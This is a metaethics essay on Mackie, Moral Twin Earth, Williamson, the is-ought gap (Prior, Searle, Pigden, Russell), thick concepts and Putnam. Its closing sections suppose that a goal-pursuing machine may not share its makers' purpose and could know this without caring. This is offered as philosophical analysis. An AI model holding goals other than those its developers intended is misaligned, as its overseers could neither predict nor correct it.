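A value is objectively prescriptive if, in Mackie's phrase, it has "to-be-pursuedness" built into it, so that anyone who came to know it would seek it, whatever they were like. His model was Plato's Form of the Good. Plato was willing to give philosopher-kings unchecked power because he believed that knowing the Good would by itself make them pursue it. Mackie thought that such a value would be utterly unlike anything else in the universe, and that people would need an equally strange faculty to detect it.

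Mackie's view does not imply that everything is permitted. Being permitted is also a moral status, so an error theorist cannot say that murder is permitted. Some scholars doubt that Mackie was an error theorist. *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist* argues that he rejected objective values without rejecting morality altogether.

Externalists can deny the first premise, at least if "prescriptive" means that a value necessarily motivates anyone who recognises it. Values that people can recognise without being motivated are much less strange than Plato's. They could still make one goal better than another, so not all goals would be unjustified. But an agent could know all about these values and still pursue something else, whereas Plato's philosopher-kings were safe because knowing the good motivated them to pursue it.

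Other realists say that strangeness is no objection, since physics is full of strange things. *The Argument from Queerness* suggests reading Mackie's argument as one about economy: we should believe only in what we need to explain the world. Physicists believe in quarks and black holes, however odd, because they need them to explain what they observe. On this reading, our best account of the world does not need objective values, so we should not believe in them. The dispute is then about whether moral facts explain anything. From the 1980s, a group of philosophers associated with Cornell University argued that they do.

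### Water, H2O and Moral Twin Earth

Cornell realists such as Richard Boyd, Nicholas Sturgeon and David Brink could accept Moore's claim that "good" does not mean the same as any descriptive word. They objected that different concepts can still refer to the same property. Just as chemists discovered that water is H2O, inquiry might reveal that goodness is a natural property.

Boyd explained how "good" could come to refer to such a property. On a causal theory of reference, a word like "water" refers to whatever regulates people's use of it. People who had never heard of hydrogen were already talking about H2O because H2O filled their lakes and rivers. If some natural property regulates the use of "good" in a similar way, then "good" refers to that property. Boyd proposed a cluster of things, such as friendship and control over one's own life, that meet important human needs and tend to sustain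 one another. Facts about these things explain some of what happens in human societies, so Boyd can also answer the appeal to economy.

Derek Parfit replied that the concept of water has a gap that the concept of goodness lacks. We think of water as whatever stuff explains how the liquid in lakes and rivers behaves, and H2O turned out to fill that gap. He thought that being good is just being good, rather than having whatever property plays some such role.

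Horgan and Timmons (1992), in *Troubles on moral twin earth*, attacked the comparison with a thought experiment adapted from Hilary Putnam. Putnam had imagined a Twin Earth whose lakes contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical structure, XYZ. When the inhabitants say "Water is not H2O", they are talking about XYZ and do not contradict us. On Moral Twin Earth, people use "right" and "wrong" as we do, to praise, to blame and to decide how to act. *Moral Twin Earth (2011)* explains the case by supposing that whether an act maximizes happiness regulates our use of "right", while something else regulates theirs, such as whether the act respects certain duties.

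Suppose that killing one person would save five, and that we call the killing right while they call it wrong. On the causal theory, each side refers to its own property and both speak truly, so the two sides disagree no more than they do about water. Yet it seems obvious that they disagree about the killing. Horgan and Timmons conclude that moral words do not get their reference the way "water" does. Moore could welcome this conclusion, but so could Stevenson, who would say that the two peoples have conflicting attitudes.

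The argument depends heavily on the impression that the two peoples really disagree, and *Return to Moral Twin Earth (2002)* argues that this impression fades with a full description of the case. The same article suggests that a realist could combine a naturalist account of moral judgments with expressivism about the last "ought" before action. The two peoples would then be talking about different properties but still be in conflict over what to do. This explains the apparent disagreement well, but a realist who accepts it concedes that the facts Boyd describes do not settle what to do. That concession has become central to the latest round of the dispute.

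### Williamson's ordinary values

Timothy Williamson, an Oxford philosopher who works mainly on logic, language and knowledge, thinks both sides have made morality seem more peculiar than it is. *Good as usual* (Williamson 2025) argues that norms and values resemble other features of reality and that people can know and describe them in similar ways. His reasoning, set out in *Moral Anti-Exceptionalism* (Williamson 2021), is that if a general theory of meaning, knowledge or properties works everywhere else, we should expect it to work for morality too until somebody gives a good reason why it does not. For example, a mathematical word, a value word and a descriptive word fit together without difficulty in the sentence "Four good nurses helped", so one theory of meaning has to cover all three.

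The part of his theory that bears on Moore is a rule for counting properties. Properties F and G are identical if and only if, necessarily, whatever has one has the other:

F = G if and only if □∀x(Fx ↔ Gx)

Here □ means "necessarily" and ∀x means "for everything". By this rule, being three-sided and being three-angled are one property of plane figures, although the words draw attention to different things. Suppose that torturing children for fun is necessarily wrong. Then "torturing children for fun" and "wrongly torturing children for fun" necessarily apply to the same acts, so they pick out one property, although only the second contains a value word. Williamson concludes that the difference between the normative and the descriptive is a difference in how we think and speak. He doesn't regard this as reducing values to natural facts, because neither description is more basic than the other.

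This gives Williamson a short answer to the queerness argument. Jonas Olson, who defends an updated version of it, finds it mysterious that a fact could count in favour of an action regardless of anyone's ends. Williamson answers that if a supposedly mysterious relation is identical to one we can describe in ordinary terms, the mystery must come from the words. He also argues that error theory undermines itself. If it is not true that torturing for fun is always impermissible, then torturing for fun is sometimes permissible, which is also a moral claim. An error theorist might resist the step from "not impermissible" to "permissible", since a landslide is not impermissible but nobody would call it permissible.

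These arguments depend heavily on the identity rule. The rule also implies that if torturing for fun is necessarily wrong, the fact that it is wrong is the same fact as the fact that 7 is prime, since both hold in every possible circumstance. Williamson accepts this as "strange, but true", but many philosophers do not. They distinguish being Socrates from belonging to the set whose only member is Socrates because only the second involves a set, even though anything that has one property necessarily has the other. Kit Fine, one of the rule's best-known critics, debated it with Williamson in March 2026 (Fine and Williamson 2026). A realist who rejects the rule can still use the Cornell realists' simpler point that two different concepts can refer to the same property.

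Williamson sees no problem with communities using "good" for different properties. A leopard chasing an impala has reason to call a catch good, and the impala has reason to call it bad. Both are correct, because each judgment concerns the animal's own needs, and what nourishes or harms an animal does not depend on what anyone thinks. He calls such values parochial, meaning real but of only local interest, and uses them to answer Sharon Street, who denies that values are independent of our attitudes. He thinks moral reflection may get beyond parochial values, as physics got beyond local appearances, but he leaves open how far. If it doesn't get far, there could be objective facts about what is good for us that a very different kind of mind would not care about.

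### Clarke-Doane's new open question

Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, agrees that realism of this kind is probably true, but objects that it takes very little to be true and leaves open what to do. If properties are as plentiful as Williamson believes, then besides the property of being what we ought to do, there is another that people on Moral Twin Earth pick out with the word "ought", which we can call being what we "twin-ought" to do.

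A traveller who had lived on both planets could know all the facts of both kinds. She would know that she ought to kill one person to save five and that she twin-ought not to, but she would still have to decide whether to do it. Moore had argued that knowing a thing to be pleasant leaves open whether it is good, and Clarke-Doane similarly argues that knowing what one ought to do leaves open whether to do it.

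Replying that she ought to do what she ought to do does not help her, because she also twin-ought to do what she twin-ought to do. Saying that our property marks a deeper division in nature does not help either. Clarke-Doane borrows an example from Matti Eklund, in which two communities use "tasty" for different foods. One community's favourites happen to share a chemical element, but nobody would infer that this community had better taste.

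A realist could also say that, for the traveller, concluding that she ought to do it is the same as deciding to do it. Clarke-Doane asks whether this "deciding" is a matter of fact. If it is, it will have a twin version too, and she can ask which version to go by. If it is a commitment and not a fact, expressivists were right about the last step from judgment to action.

This is a good argument that knowledge alone never settles a decision, but a much weaker one against objective norms. Clarke-Doane stipulates that the traveller really ought to kill the one and has most reason to, so if she refuses, she acts against the stronger reasons. He also says that the problem affects every theory on which moral claims state facts, not just Williamson's. Realists who hoped, like Plato, that knowing the good would make people pursue it should be disappointed, but those who claimed only that some goals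 are better supported by reasons than others can accept nearly everything he says.

Moore, Ayer, Mackie and Boyd could all agree that "good" does not mean "pleasant". They disagree about other premises, namely Ayer's test of meaning, Mackie's requirement that values be prescriptive, and Boyd's theory of how words refer. So the conceptual gap does not by itself settle whether there are objective norms. A writer who concludes from this gap that no goal is better than any other needs a further premise, and most of the argument will have to be about that premise.

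## Prior's disjunction and Searle's promise: attempts to derive an "ought" from an "is"

The is-ought gap is about deductions, whereas Moore's argument was about definitions. In the early 1960s, two philosophers published deductions that seemed to derive an "ought" from an "is". Arthur Prior, a New Zealand logician, used only elementary logic. John Searle, an American philosopher of language, started from a promise to pay five dollars.

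### Prior's dilemma

Prior had defended the gap in a book of 1949, but he recanted in his article "The Autonomy of Ethics" (1960). His best-known example has one premise:

- Tea-drinking is common in England.
- So tea-drinking is common in England, or else all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

This is valid, because "A or B" is true whenever A is. A companion inference uses the "or else" sentence as a premise:

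- Tea-drinking is not common in England.
- Tea-drinking is common in England, or else all New Zealanders ought to be shot.
- So all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

This is valid too, since the first premise rules out one of the two alternatives in the second. If the "or else" sentence is a moral claim, the tea-drinking inference derives a moral claim from a plain fact about England. If it isn't, the companion inference derives a moral conclusion without any moral premise. Either way, an "ought" follows from an "is". Pigden (2025), in his review of *Barriers to Entailment*, points out that Prior needed no special assumptions about morality to get this result.

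Humberstone explains in *A Farewell to Fragility* why it doesn't help to classify the "or else" sentence as mixed rather than moral or descriptive. The gap was supposed to separate moral claims from all others. If mixed sentences count as non-moral, the companion inference still reaches a moral conclusion from entirely non-moral premises.

Another reply is to give up a rule of logic. Beall (2011), in *A neglected reply to Prior's dilemma*, rejects the step from "A" to "A or B" when B is an "ought" claim. He supposes that "ought" claims are sometimes neither true nor false, and that a compound sentence containing such a claim isn't true either. The "or else" sentence could then fail to be true even though the English drink plenty of tea, which blocks the inference. But many realists reject the assumption that "ought" claims can lack a truth value, and most people have better grounds for trusting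 the rule than for making that assumption.

### Pigden's repair

Pigden keeps the rules of logic and restates the gap. Prior's premise about tea also entails that either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders are hedgehogs. It would still entail Prior's conclusion if "ought to be shot" were replaced with "ought to be pampered". Any other words of the same grammatical type could replace the moral words in that conclusion, and the inference would still be valid.

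Pigden makes this exact. An expression is idle (he says "vacuous") in the conclusion of a valid argument if we can replace it throughout the conclusion with any other expression of its grammatical type and the argument remains valid. He then proves that in ordinary logic, the logic of words like "and", "not", "all" and "some", every predicate that appears in the conclusion but not in the premises is idle. The proof is short:

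1. Suppose an argument is valid, and its conclusion contains a predicate F that the premises lack.
2. Suppose also that F is not idle, so that putting some other predicate G in its place makes the argument invalid. Then there is a way of interpreting the words on which the premises are true and the new conclusion is false.
3. Keep that interpretation, but let F mean what G means. The premises do not contain F, so they are still true.
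4. The original conclusion now has the same truth value as the new one, so it is false. The original argument was therefore invalid after all, which contradicts the first step.

In the companion inference, "ought to be shot" already appears in a premise, so replacing it with "are hedgehogs" in the conclusion alone would make the inference invalid. Pigden therefore counts the "or else" sentence as moral when it is a premise of the companion inference, but not when it is the conclusion of the tea-drinking inference. This is reasonable if the question is what the moral words contribute to each argument, though it may seem like cheating.

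Prior had noticed that the moral words in some of his examples made no difference to whether the inference was valid, but he thought one example was an exception. Undertakers are church officers, so if church officers ought to be reverent, undertakers ought to be reverent. Replacing only one of the two "oughts" does make this inference invalid. Pigden answers that the fair test is to replace both at once, as with any repeated word. The inference then stays valid, since it follows equally that if church officers are hedgehogs, undertakers are hedgehogs.

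The proof is limited to words whose interpretation logicians allow to vary. Logical words such as "not" can appear in a conclusion without appearing in the premises, and deontic logicians treat "ought" as a logical word with its own laws. One proposed law is that "ought" implies "can". George Mavrodes pointed out in 1964 that, under this law, "she cannot save him" would imply that it is not the case that she ought to save him. The inference depends on the word "ought", because replacing "ought to" with "wants to" would make it invalid.

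Pigden replies that "ought" has no logical laws. Standard deontic logic implies that it ought to be the case that it is either raining or not raining, which he considers absurd. He also argues that people can deny that "ought" implies "can" without contradicting themselves. Martin Luther, for example, thought that God's foreknowledge made every human act necessary, and also that people ought not to do some of the things they do. Luther may have been badly mistaken, but logic alone could not show it. On Pigden's view, anyone who argues from "cannot" to "not obliged" relies on a further moral premise.

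The logician Gerhard Schurz proved a version of the is-ought gap that holds even if "ought" is treated as a logical word. In Pigden's example, if the logic has no built-in principle connecting what ought to be with what is, anyone who could derive a conclusion containing "we ought to smite the godless" from non-moral premises could also derive a parallel conclusion containing "we ought to smite the godly". An "ought" derived this way therefore gives no reason to choose one act over another.

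### Barrier theorems

Gillian Russell wanted a proof that also covered Mavrodes's argument and explained why people find the is-ought gap so plausible. She and Greg Restall had already treated the gap as one of several "inferential barriers" in *Barriers to Consequence* (Restall and Russell, 2010). Their theorem classed Prior's disjunction as neither descriptive nor normative, which left open whether it could follow from a description. Vranas (2010), in *Comments on Greg Restall & Gillian Russell's "Barriers to Implication"*, also objected that "A is necessary" entails "A is obligatory". Russell revised the theorem to deal with both problems in *How to prove Hume's Law* (2022), and she develops the approach at length in her book *Barriers to Entailment* (2023).

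A barrier exists when premises of one kind never entail conclusions of another kind. According to Russell, this is because a certain kind of change can make the conclusion false while the premises stay true. For the is-ought barrier, that change is in standards.

In her formal models there is a set of possible worlds. One of them is the actual world, and some of them are ideal. "It ought to be that p" is true if p is true in every ideal world. Write M ~ M′ if two models differ at most in which worlds are ideal, and M ⊨ X if X is true in M. Then:

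- Premises D are *descriptive* if changing the ideals never makes them false: whenever M ⊨ D and M ~ M′, M′ ⊨ D.
- A conclusion N is *normative* if changing the ideals sometimes makes it false: for some M ~ M′, M ⊨ N but not M′ ⊨ N.

The theorem is that a descriptive sentence D does not entail a normative sentence N unless, for every model in which D is true, N stays true however the ideals are changed.

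Let D be "tea-drinking is common in England" and N be "all New Zealanders ought to be shot". In a model where both are true, somebody shoots all the New Zealanders in every ideal world. If the ideals are changed to include a world where they are alive and well, N becomes false, but D stays true because the English still drink tea. D therefore does not entail N.

Prior's disjunction is normative by this definition, because its truth depends on the ideals when tea-drinking is rare. The tea-drinking inference falls under the exception, because the disjunction is true whatever the ideals are when tea-drinking is common. In the companion inference, the premises taken together are normative, since a change of ideals can make the disjunction false when tea-drinking is rare. So neither inference goes from descriptive premises to a normative conclusion that depends on the choice of ideals.

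Mavrodes's argument falls under the exception too. If she saves him in no possible world, then she saves him in no ideal world, whichever worlds we count as ideal.

A sceptic could object that the exception is too convenient, because it covers every valid argument from descriptive premises to a normative conclusion. Descriptive premises stay true under every change of ideals, so anything they entail does too. Russell defends the exception as well motivated, because it picks out exactly the cases in which the usual reason for expecting a barrier fails. Her defence seems right. Any normative conclusion we can deduce from descriptions alone would hold under any ideals, so no such deduction can favour one set of ideals over another. A proof that one final goal is better than another would need to do that.

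But in the models, any worlds can be chosen as ideal, just as "hedgehog" can be given any meaning in logic. A realist may think that the facts of the actual world determine which worlds are ideal, and that the same facts could not have made different worlds ideal. Pigden notes that the theorem does not threaten this view. A principle connecting certain natural facts with certain moral facts might be necessarily true without being a truth of logic, just as water is necessarily H2O although logic alone cannot prove it.

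### The barrier is not unique to "ought"

Russell's general theorem covers several other barriers, which people accept with much less argument. Three of them have the same structure:

| Barrier | Change that can make only the conclusion false | An exception |
|---|---|---|
| No universal conclusions from particular premises | Adding individuals | "Burgess fled to Russia, so either Burgess fled or every spy did" |
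| No conclusions about the future from premises about the past | Changing what happens later | "It rained today, so tomorrow it will be true that it has rained" |
| No "ought" from "is" | Changing which worlds are ideal | "She cannot save him, so it is not the case that she ought to" |

The Cambridge spies Burgess and Maclean fled to Russia. In a model that contains no other Cambridge spies, all the Cambridge spies fled to Russia. If we add Anthony Blunt, who stayed in Britain, this universal conclusion becomes false, but the premises about Burgess and Maclean remain true.

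Another barrier concerns words like "I" and "here". A man who knows that the police will arrest the chief suspect can't deduce that they will arrest him if he doesn't know that he is the suspect. The philosopher David Lewis imagined two gods, one on the tallest mountain and one on the coldest. Each knows every truth that can be stated without such words, but neither can work out which god he is.

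Nobody concludes from these barriers that there are no facts about the future, about all spies, or about who the chief suspect is. As Pigden notes, the barriers therefore support the conclusion he drew from hedgehogs, that the is-ought gap, though real, is no reason to deny that there are facts about value.

Pigden also has a plausible account of how the gap got that reputation. In the middle of the twentieth century many philosophers, including Ayer, tied meaning to observation. On this theory, "there is a hedgehog in front of me" follows, more or less, from statements about what I see and would feel if I touched it. Moral claims don't follow from such statements, so ethics seemed to be the only subject cut off from the evidence. Hare concluded that moral judgments must differ in kind from descriptions. Philippa Foot, another Oxford philosopher, resisted that conclusion by denying the gap.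 Without the observational theory of meaning, every subject has such gaps, so neither Hare's conclusion nor Foot's denial is necessary.

The barriers still differ in a way that the logic doesn't capture. People cross the barrier between past and future every day without deduction. An astronomer predicts an eclipse from past observations, and everybody can later see whether she was right. There is no equally accepted way to check an "ought". Anyone who thinks that facts can support goals without deduction has to explain how, and Mackie would have doubted that there was a way. But this is a doubt about moral evidence, and it needs its own argument. The lack of a deduction from facts to goals isn't enough to justify it, because the astronomer can't deduce her prediction from her observations either.

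### Searle's promise

Prior's conclusions are of no use to anyone who wants to know what to do. Searle's derivation is much more ambitious, because it ends with an instruction that a particular man could follow. Searle (1964), in *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"*, sets it out in five lines, which in slightly shortened form are:

1. Jones uttered the words "I hereby promise to pay you five dollars" to Smith.
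2. Jones promised to pay Smith five dollars.
3. Jones placed himself under an obligation to pay.
4. Jones is under an obligation to pay.
5. Jones ought to pay.

Searle doesn't think that each line entails the next without help. He adds premises, and argues that none of them is evaluative.

To get from line 1 to line 2, Searle adds a fact about English, that anyone who utters those words in certain conditions makes a promise. He also adds that the conditions hold. For example, Jones and Smith are both conscious and speak English, and Jones is serious, not acting in a play, telling a joke or under hypnosis. Any observer could check these facts.

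The step from line 2 to line 3 relies only on the meaning of "promise". Searle holds that to promise is by definition to place oneself under an obligation, which is how a promise differs from a statement of intention.

To get from line 3 to line 4, Searle adds that other things are equal. They would not be equal if, for instance, Smith had released Jones from the promise, because Jones would then no longer have the obligation. If nothing like that has happened, he thinks it is a tautology that someone who has placed himself under an obligation is under one.

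The step from line 4 to line 5 needs a similar clause for a different reason. Jones might still be under the obligation, but something more important, such as an earlier promise, might override it. If nothing does, then Jones ought to do what he is obliged to do, and Searle regards this too as a tautology. He stresses that the final "ought" does not depend on what Jones wants, as advice about how to keep Smith's friendship would.

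James and Judith Jarvis Thomson objected the same year that "other things are equal" is really a moral premise. To know that nothing overrides the promise, we have to know that Jones has no weightier duty, such as using the money to save a destitute relative. Searle replies that the clause requires only that nobody can in fact give a reason against paying, which is sometimes true. If that reply fails, he would move the clause into the conclusion, which becomes "other things being equal, Jones ought to pay". Pigden agrees that this change answers the Thomsons' objection, since a conditional duty is still a duty and many moral principles are conditional.

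### The rules of the promising game

Hare (1964) raises a more serious objection in *The Promising Game*. He thought the institution of promising itself brings in a normative premise. To conclude that Jones ought to pay, we have to accept the institution's rules, not just know what they are.

Searle anticipated a similar objection. He distinguishes asking whether we ought to have an institution of promising from asking, within the institution, whether people ought to keep their promises. He thinks the second question is as empty as asking whether triangles have three sides. He also considers the suggestion that an anthropologist could report every step without endorsing any of them, by saying only what Jones ought to do according to the people she studies. Searle answers that such a report would be a different argument, and that his own is valid when we take the words literally.

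But somebody who understands promising perfectly can still deny that promises create duties. William Godwin, a radical philosopher of the 1790s, argued that whatever a person promises to do is nearly always right or wrong already, so he should do it if it is right and refuse if it is wrong, whether or not he promised. Godwin's view is eccentric, but he plainly knew what a promise was. So it cannot be true by definition that people ought to keep their promises, even with other things equal.

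Pigden makes the same point with a duel. In 1829 Lord Winchilsea publicly accused the Duke of Wellington of plotting to bring in "Popery" and refused to apologise, so Wellington challenged him. Under the code of honour, a gentleman who received a valid challenge had an obligation to fight or apologise, other things being equal. An argument with the same structure as Searle's therefore starts from the words Wellington used and concludes that Winchilsea ought to fight or apologise. Many people at the time understood the code but thought duelling barbaric. For them the argument established only what Winchilsea ought to do according to the rules of duelling.

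Searle later tried to block such parallels by claiming that nobody can have an obligation without having in some way consented to it, as Jones had and Winchilsea hadn't. Pigden thinks Searle invented this requirement for this purpose. Orestes in Greek tragedy has a duty to avenge his father and not to kill his mother, though he consented to neither. For most of history, subjects have believed they were born with a duty to obey their king. Even if they were wrong, they weren't misusing the word "duty".

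Hare and Pigden have the stronger case. When Magnus Carlsen puts Viswanathan Anand in check, it follows that Anand ought to move his king, block the attack or take the attacking piece, but only according to the rules of chess. If a fire breaks out in the hall, he ought to leave instead. Similarly, the facts about Jones imply only that, according to the rules of promising, he ought to pay. *The Varieties of Normativity* describes the "ought" that Searle derives as humble and very different from the one that has preoccupied moral philosophers. To derive a moral "ought", we need the further premise that people morally ought to follow the rules of promising, which may well be true but is not a description.

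Even if Searle were right, he would not have refuted the logical version of the distinction. His steps depend on the meanings of "promise" and "obligation", just as the step from "bachelor" to "no wife" depends on the meaning of "bachelor", so they count only against the conceptual version. He does show that many ordinary facts, such as the fact that Jones promised, come with standards, because someone who couldn't say what Jones was now supposed to do wouldn't know what a promise was.

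### A watch that keeps poor time

MacIntyre returned to the subject in *After Virtue* (1981), with arguments that do not mention obligations. One, borrowed from Prior, infers from "He is a sea-captain" that "He ought to do whatever a sea-captain ought to do." This argument fails Pigden's test. The same premise entails that he eats whatever every sea-captain eats, so the argument's validity does not depend on the word "ought".

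MacIntyre's example of a watch is harder to dismiss. In the version Vallicella discusses in *After MacIntyre*, the argument goes from "this watch is inaccurate" to "this is a bad watch". A jeweller could establish the premise with a better clock. The conclusion is an evaluation, yet it would be very odd to accept the premise and deny the conclusion. MacIntyre explained this by calling "watch" a functional concept. We understand what a watch is partly by knowing what watches are for, so we cannot define "watch" independently of "good watch".

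Vallicella objects that the argument needs the unstated premise that every inaccurate watch is a bad one. If MacIntyre replies that the word "watch" supplies that premise, then its meaning already includes a standard, and the argument did not start from a pure description. Vallicella adds that accuracy cannot be part of what makes something a watch, because then a stopped watch would not be a watch, and no watch could ever need repair.

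MacIntyre could answer the point about repairs by saying that a watch is something *designed* to tell the time, which is true even of a broken watch. The dictionary definition that Vallicella quotes also uses the word "designed". What a maker intended is a historical fact. From "its maker designed it to tell the time" and "it tells the time badly", it follows that the watch does badly what its maker designed it to do. If "bad watch" means only this, MacIntyre's inference is sound and its conclusion is a kind of fact.

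But then the evaluation is as limited as the "ought" in chess. It doesn't give anyone a reason to mend the watch, since the owner may only want a paperweight. Similarly, a thumbscrew that works well is a good thumbscrew, even if it would be better if nobody had made it. To get from "bad of its kind" to a conclusion about what anyone should do, we need a premise about whether the purpose is worth serving.

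MacIntyre used the example of a watch because he thought the older moral tradition had treated "man" as a functional concept too. For Aristotle, human beings have a characteristic work, and a good man does it well, just as a good watch keeps time well. If that is right, we could judge how well somebody is living from facts about human nature. Modern philosophers mostly reply that a person, unlike a watch, has no function except those he adopts or other people give him. Foot defended norms in nature without appealing to a divine maker. Vallicella thinks the dispute ends in a standoff, because he starts by assuming that facts and values are separate, while Aristotle and MacIntyre assume that they are not.

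### What a maker's purpose shows about an artifact's goals

An artifact's purpose is different from its goals, if it has any. A watch has a purpose but no goals, so when it runs slow, it isn't aiming at the wrong time. A guide dog is a more useful comparison for a machine that pursues goals, although it is not an artifact. Its trainer prepared it to lead a blind man safely through town, and we can call it a good or bad guide dog by that standard. The dog also has its own goals, which may include chasing squirrels.

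The trainer's purpose doesn't guarantee that the dog shares it. If it did, there would be no bad guide dogs, just as there would be no bad watches if a watchmaker's intention were enough to make a watch keep time. So a machine that engineers built to serve some end may not have that end as its final goal. If it pursues something else, it is a bad machine of its kind, but it could understand and accept this and still have no desire to be a good one.

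A maker's purpose does not justify a goal either. Somebody could train a dog to attack strangers, and the dog might do it very well. Whether an artifact's goal is good depends partly on whether its maker's purpose was good, and calling the artifact good of its kind doesn't settle that.

The purpose is still useful evidence about the goals. Trainers choose puppies with a suitable temperament, reward them for stopping at kerbs and withdraw the ones that keep chasing squirrels. Anyone who knows this can predict a good deal about what a working guide dog will do. How much we can infer about an artifact's goals from its maker's purpose depends on how well the maker can shape those goals and check the result. That is a factual question about methods, and the answer doesn't depend on whether the word for the artifact implies a standard.

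### From sentences to wants

All these results are about which sentences follow from which. Entailment guarantees only that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. It doesn't guarantee that anyone who believes the premises will draw the conclusion, let alone that they will want any particular thing. Even if Searle's derivation had succeeded, Jones could follow it, agree that he ought to pay Smith, and keep the five dollars. An internalist would expect him to feel at least some motivation to pay, but that expectation comes from a theory about moral judgment, not from the derivation.

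We learn equally little about wants from the failure of such derivations. "Jones will want to keep the money" is a descriptive claim about the future and contains no "ought", so the is-ought barrier does not apply to it. The barrier between past and future does apply, so nobody can deduce from Jones's past alone what he will want. But his friends can still make a good guess, especially if he has owed them money before.

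## The word "cruel" and concepts that both describe and evaluate

The arguments so far have mostly concerned general value words, such as "good", "wrong" and "ought". Someone who hears only that a man did something wrong learns almost nothing about what he did. If she hears that he was cruel, she learns that he probably hurt a person or an animal, and that he either enjoyed it or didn't care. Calling him cruel also criticizes him. "Cruel" seems to describe and evaluate at once, so it is not obvious which side of the fact-value distinction it belongs on.

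In 1985 the English moral philosopher Bernard Williams introduced the term "thick concepts" for those that both describe and evaluate, in contrast to thin ones like "good" and "right". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* notes that Hare had made a similar distinction in 1952. Williams held that what the world is like determines whether a thick concept applies, and that when it does apply, we usually have a reason to act. Whether a jailer is cruel depends on how he treats his prisoners, so people can be mistaken about it, and his cruelty is usually a reason to dismiss him.

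In 1958 Philippa Foot used a thick word against the is-ought gap. Her example was "rude", but the same argument works with "cruel":

- He hurt the cat just for fun.
- So he was cruel to it.
- So what he did was bad in at least one way.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* gives a common reply, that the same pattern would prove too much. It would lead from "that was an overt sexual display" to "that was lewd" to "that was bad in at least one way". Many people accept the description but see nothing bad in the display. They might call it "lewd" only in inverted commas, and somebody could do the same with "cruel". Foot's answer to people who avoid a word in this way was that a dried plum is still a prune even if you refuse to call it one. But her steps depend on what the words mean, so, like Searle's, they could refute only the conceptual version of the distinction,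 not the logical one.

### An outsider who tries to use the word

Another claim about thick concepts, that nobody could apply a word like "cruel" to new cases without grasping its evaluative point, has had more influence than Foot's derivation. Williams traced the idea to a seminar with Foot and the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch, and McDowell gave the fullest argument for it in 1981.

Imagine an anthropologist who records every use of "cruel" in an English town but doesn't try to understand why anybody objects to cruelty. Her notes say that people applied the word to a boy who pulled the legs off a spider, a prison guard who falsely told a prisoner that his wife had stopped writing, and guests who laughed at a man's stammer. She then has to judge two new cases, a dentist who hurts a frightened child and a woman who ignores her dying father's calls because she enjoys thinking of him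 waiting. The townspeople see at once that the woman is cruel and the dentist isn't, but it is hard to say how the anthropologist could work this out from her notes.

McDowell's argument has two premises:

1. If a purely descriptive part of the meaning of "cruel" settled which acts the word applies to, the anthropologist could learn to apply it correctly without grasping its evaluative point.
2. She could not.

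So no purely descriptive part of its meaning settles which acts are cruel.

According to McDowell, she would have to try to make sense of the townspeople's disapproval, but she would not have to share it. *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument* (Blomberg, 2007) quotes him as saying that there "need be no difficulty" about predicting a community's use of a word without sharing its attitude. Williams similarly required an observer to grasp the point of the concept in imagination.

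Philosophers who accept the argument usually think that cruel acts are "shapeless", meaning that what they have in common can be seen only from an evaluative point of view. That would explain why the anthropologist fails, but it won't persuade anyone who thinks she would succeed. Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, argues that accepting shapelessness also requires accepting holism, roughly the view that whether a feature counts for or against an act depends on the act's other features, and particularism, roughly the view that moral judgment does not rest on general principles.

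### Putnam's three arguments

Hilary Putnam made "cruel" his main example against what he called the fact/value dichotomy. In *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays* (2004, first published in 2002), he accepts that there is a distinction between facts and values. He says we can separate ethical judgments from others, just as we can separate chemical judgments from others, and that nothing metaphysical follows. He rejects the dichotomy, which is the further thesis that ethics is not about matters of fact, and which people use to put values beyond rational argument. He gives three separate arguments against it.

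One argument against a sharp fact-value distinction is historical. Ayer and the other logical positivists denied that ethical claims state facts, because "cruelty is wrong" seemed neither true by definition nor testable by observation. But physicists needed words such as "electron", which nobody could define in terms of observations. By 1938 Rudolf Carnap, a leading positivist, had accepted such words as long as the theory as a whole improved our predictions. Around 1950 W. V. Quine argued that nobody can sort every statement of such a theory into fact or convention. He described our inherited beliefs as a grey fabric, "black with fact and white with convention". The economist Vivian Walsh added that, for all the positivists could tell, the fabric might be red with values too, since they no longer had a clear notion of fact that could exclude ethics.

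This is a good argument against the positivists, but other defences of the dichotomy survive it. Putnam acknowledges that the dichotomy's supporters now rely on metaphysics, as Mackie did. The is-ought gap also survives. Putnam writes that nobody, including Hume, has ever taken it as merely a claim about which inferences are valid, but Pigden does take it that way. His proof doesn't use the positivists' notions of fact or analytic truth.

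Putnam argues that scientists cannot do without values. When several theories fit the observations, scientists prefer the simplest, most coherent or most plausible one, and such preferences rest on judgments about how people ought to reason. Carnap tried for years to replace these judgments with a mechanical procedure, but failed. We also cannot check independently that these standards lead to the truth, because anyone surveying their past successes would have to use the same standards to decide which records to trust. Putnam accepts this circularity and calls it "justification enough for most of us".

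Faerna (2008), in *Moral Disagreement and the "Fact/Value Entanglement"*, agrees that facts and values are entangled. But he sees a difficulty if two communities disagree about whether bullfighting is cruel and each can justify its standards only by appealing to those same standards. Putnam advises them to keep discussing the matter in a democratic spirit. Faerna asks whether this advice is more than a statement of values that Putnam's readers already share.

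Putnam's theories of truth also caused him trouble. In the 1980s he held that a statement is true if it would be rational to accept under ideal conditions. *Putnam on the Fact-Value Dichotomy* (Bergström, 2002) points out that if "rational to accept" is evaluative, and every statement is equivalent to the statement that it is true, then every statement is equivalent to an evaluation, even "snow is white". Putnam later held that empirical statements are true if they correspond to the world, and ethical ones if we have sufficient warrant for asserting them. *Putnam's Alethic Pluralism and the Fact-Value Dichotomy* (Salis, 2021) objects that this view needs a line between factual and ethical subjects, which is hard to draw if facts and values are inseparable. Putnam could answer that his modest distinction between facts and values is enough to draw it.

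Even if the argument from science succeeds, it has little bearing on final goals. A poisoner needs a simple and coherent theory of what arsenic does, just as a doctor does. An intelligent machine would also need standards for choosing between hypotheses, so it could not be entirely free of values. But those are standards for finding things out, and they give it no reason to cure people rather than poison them. Putnam's argument does not support the stronger claim, made by some writers, that evolved intelligence is value-laden in other ways too.

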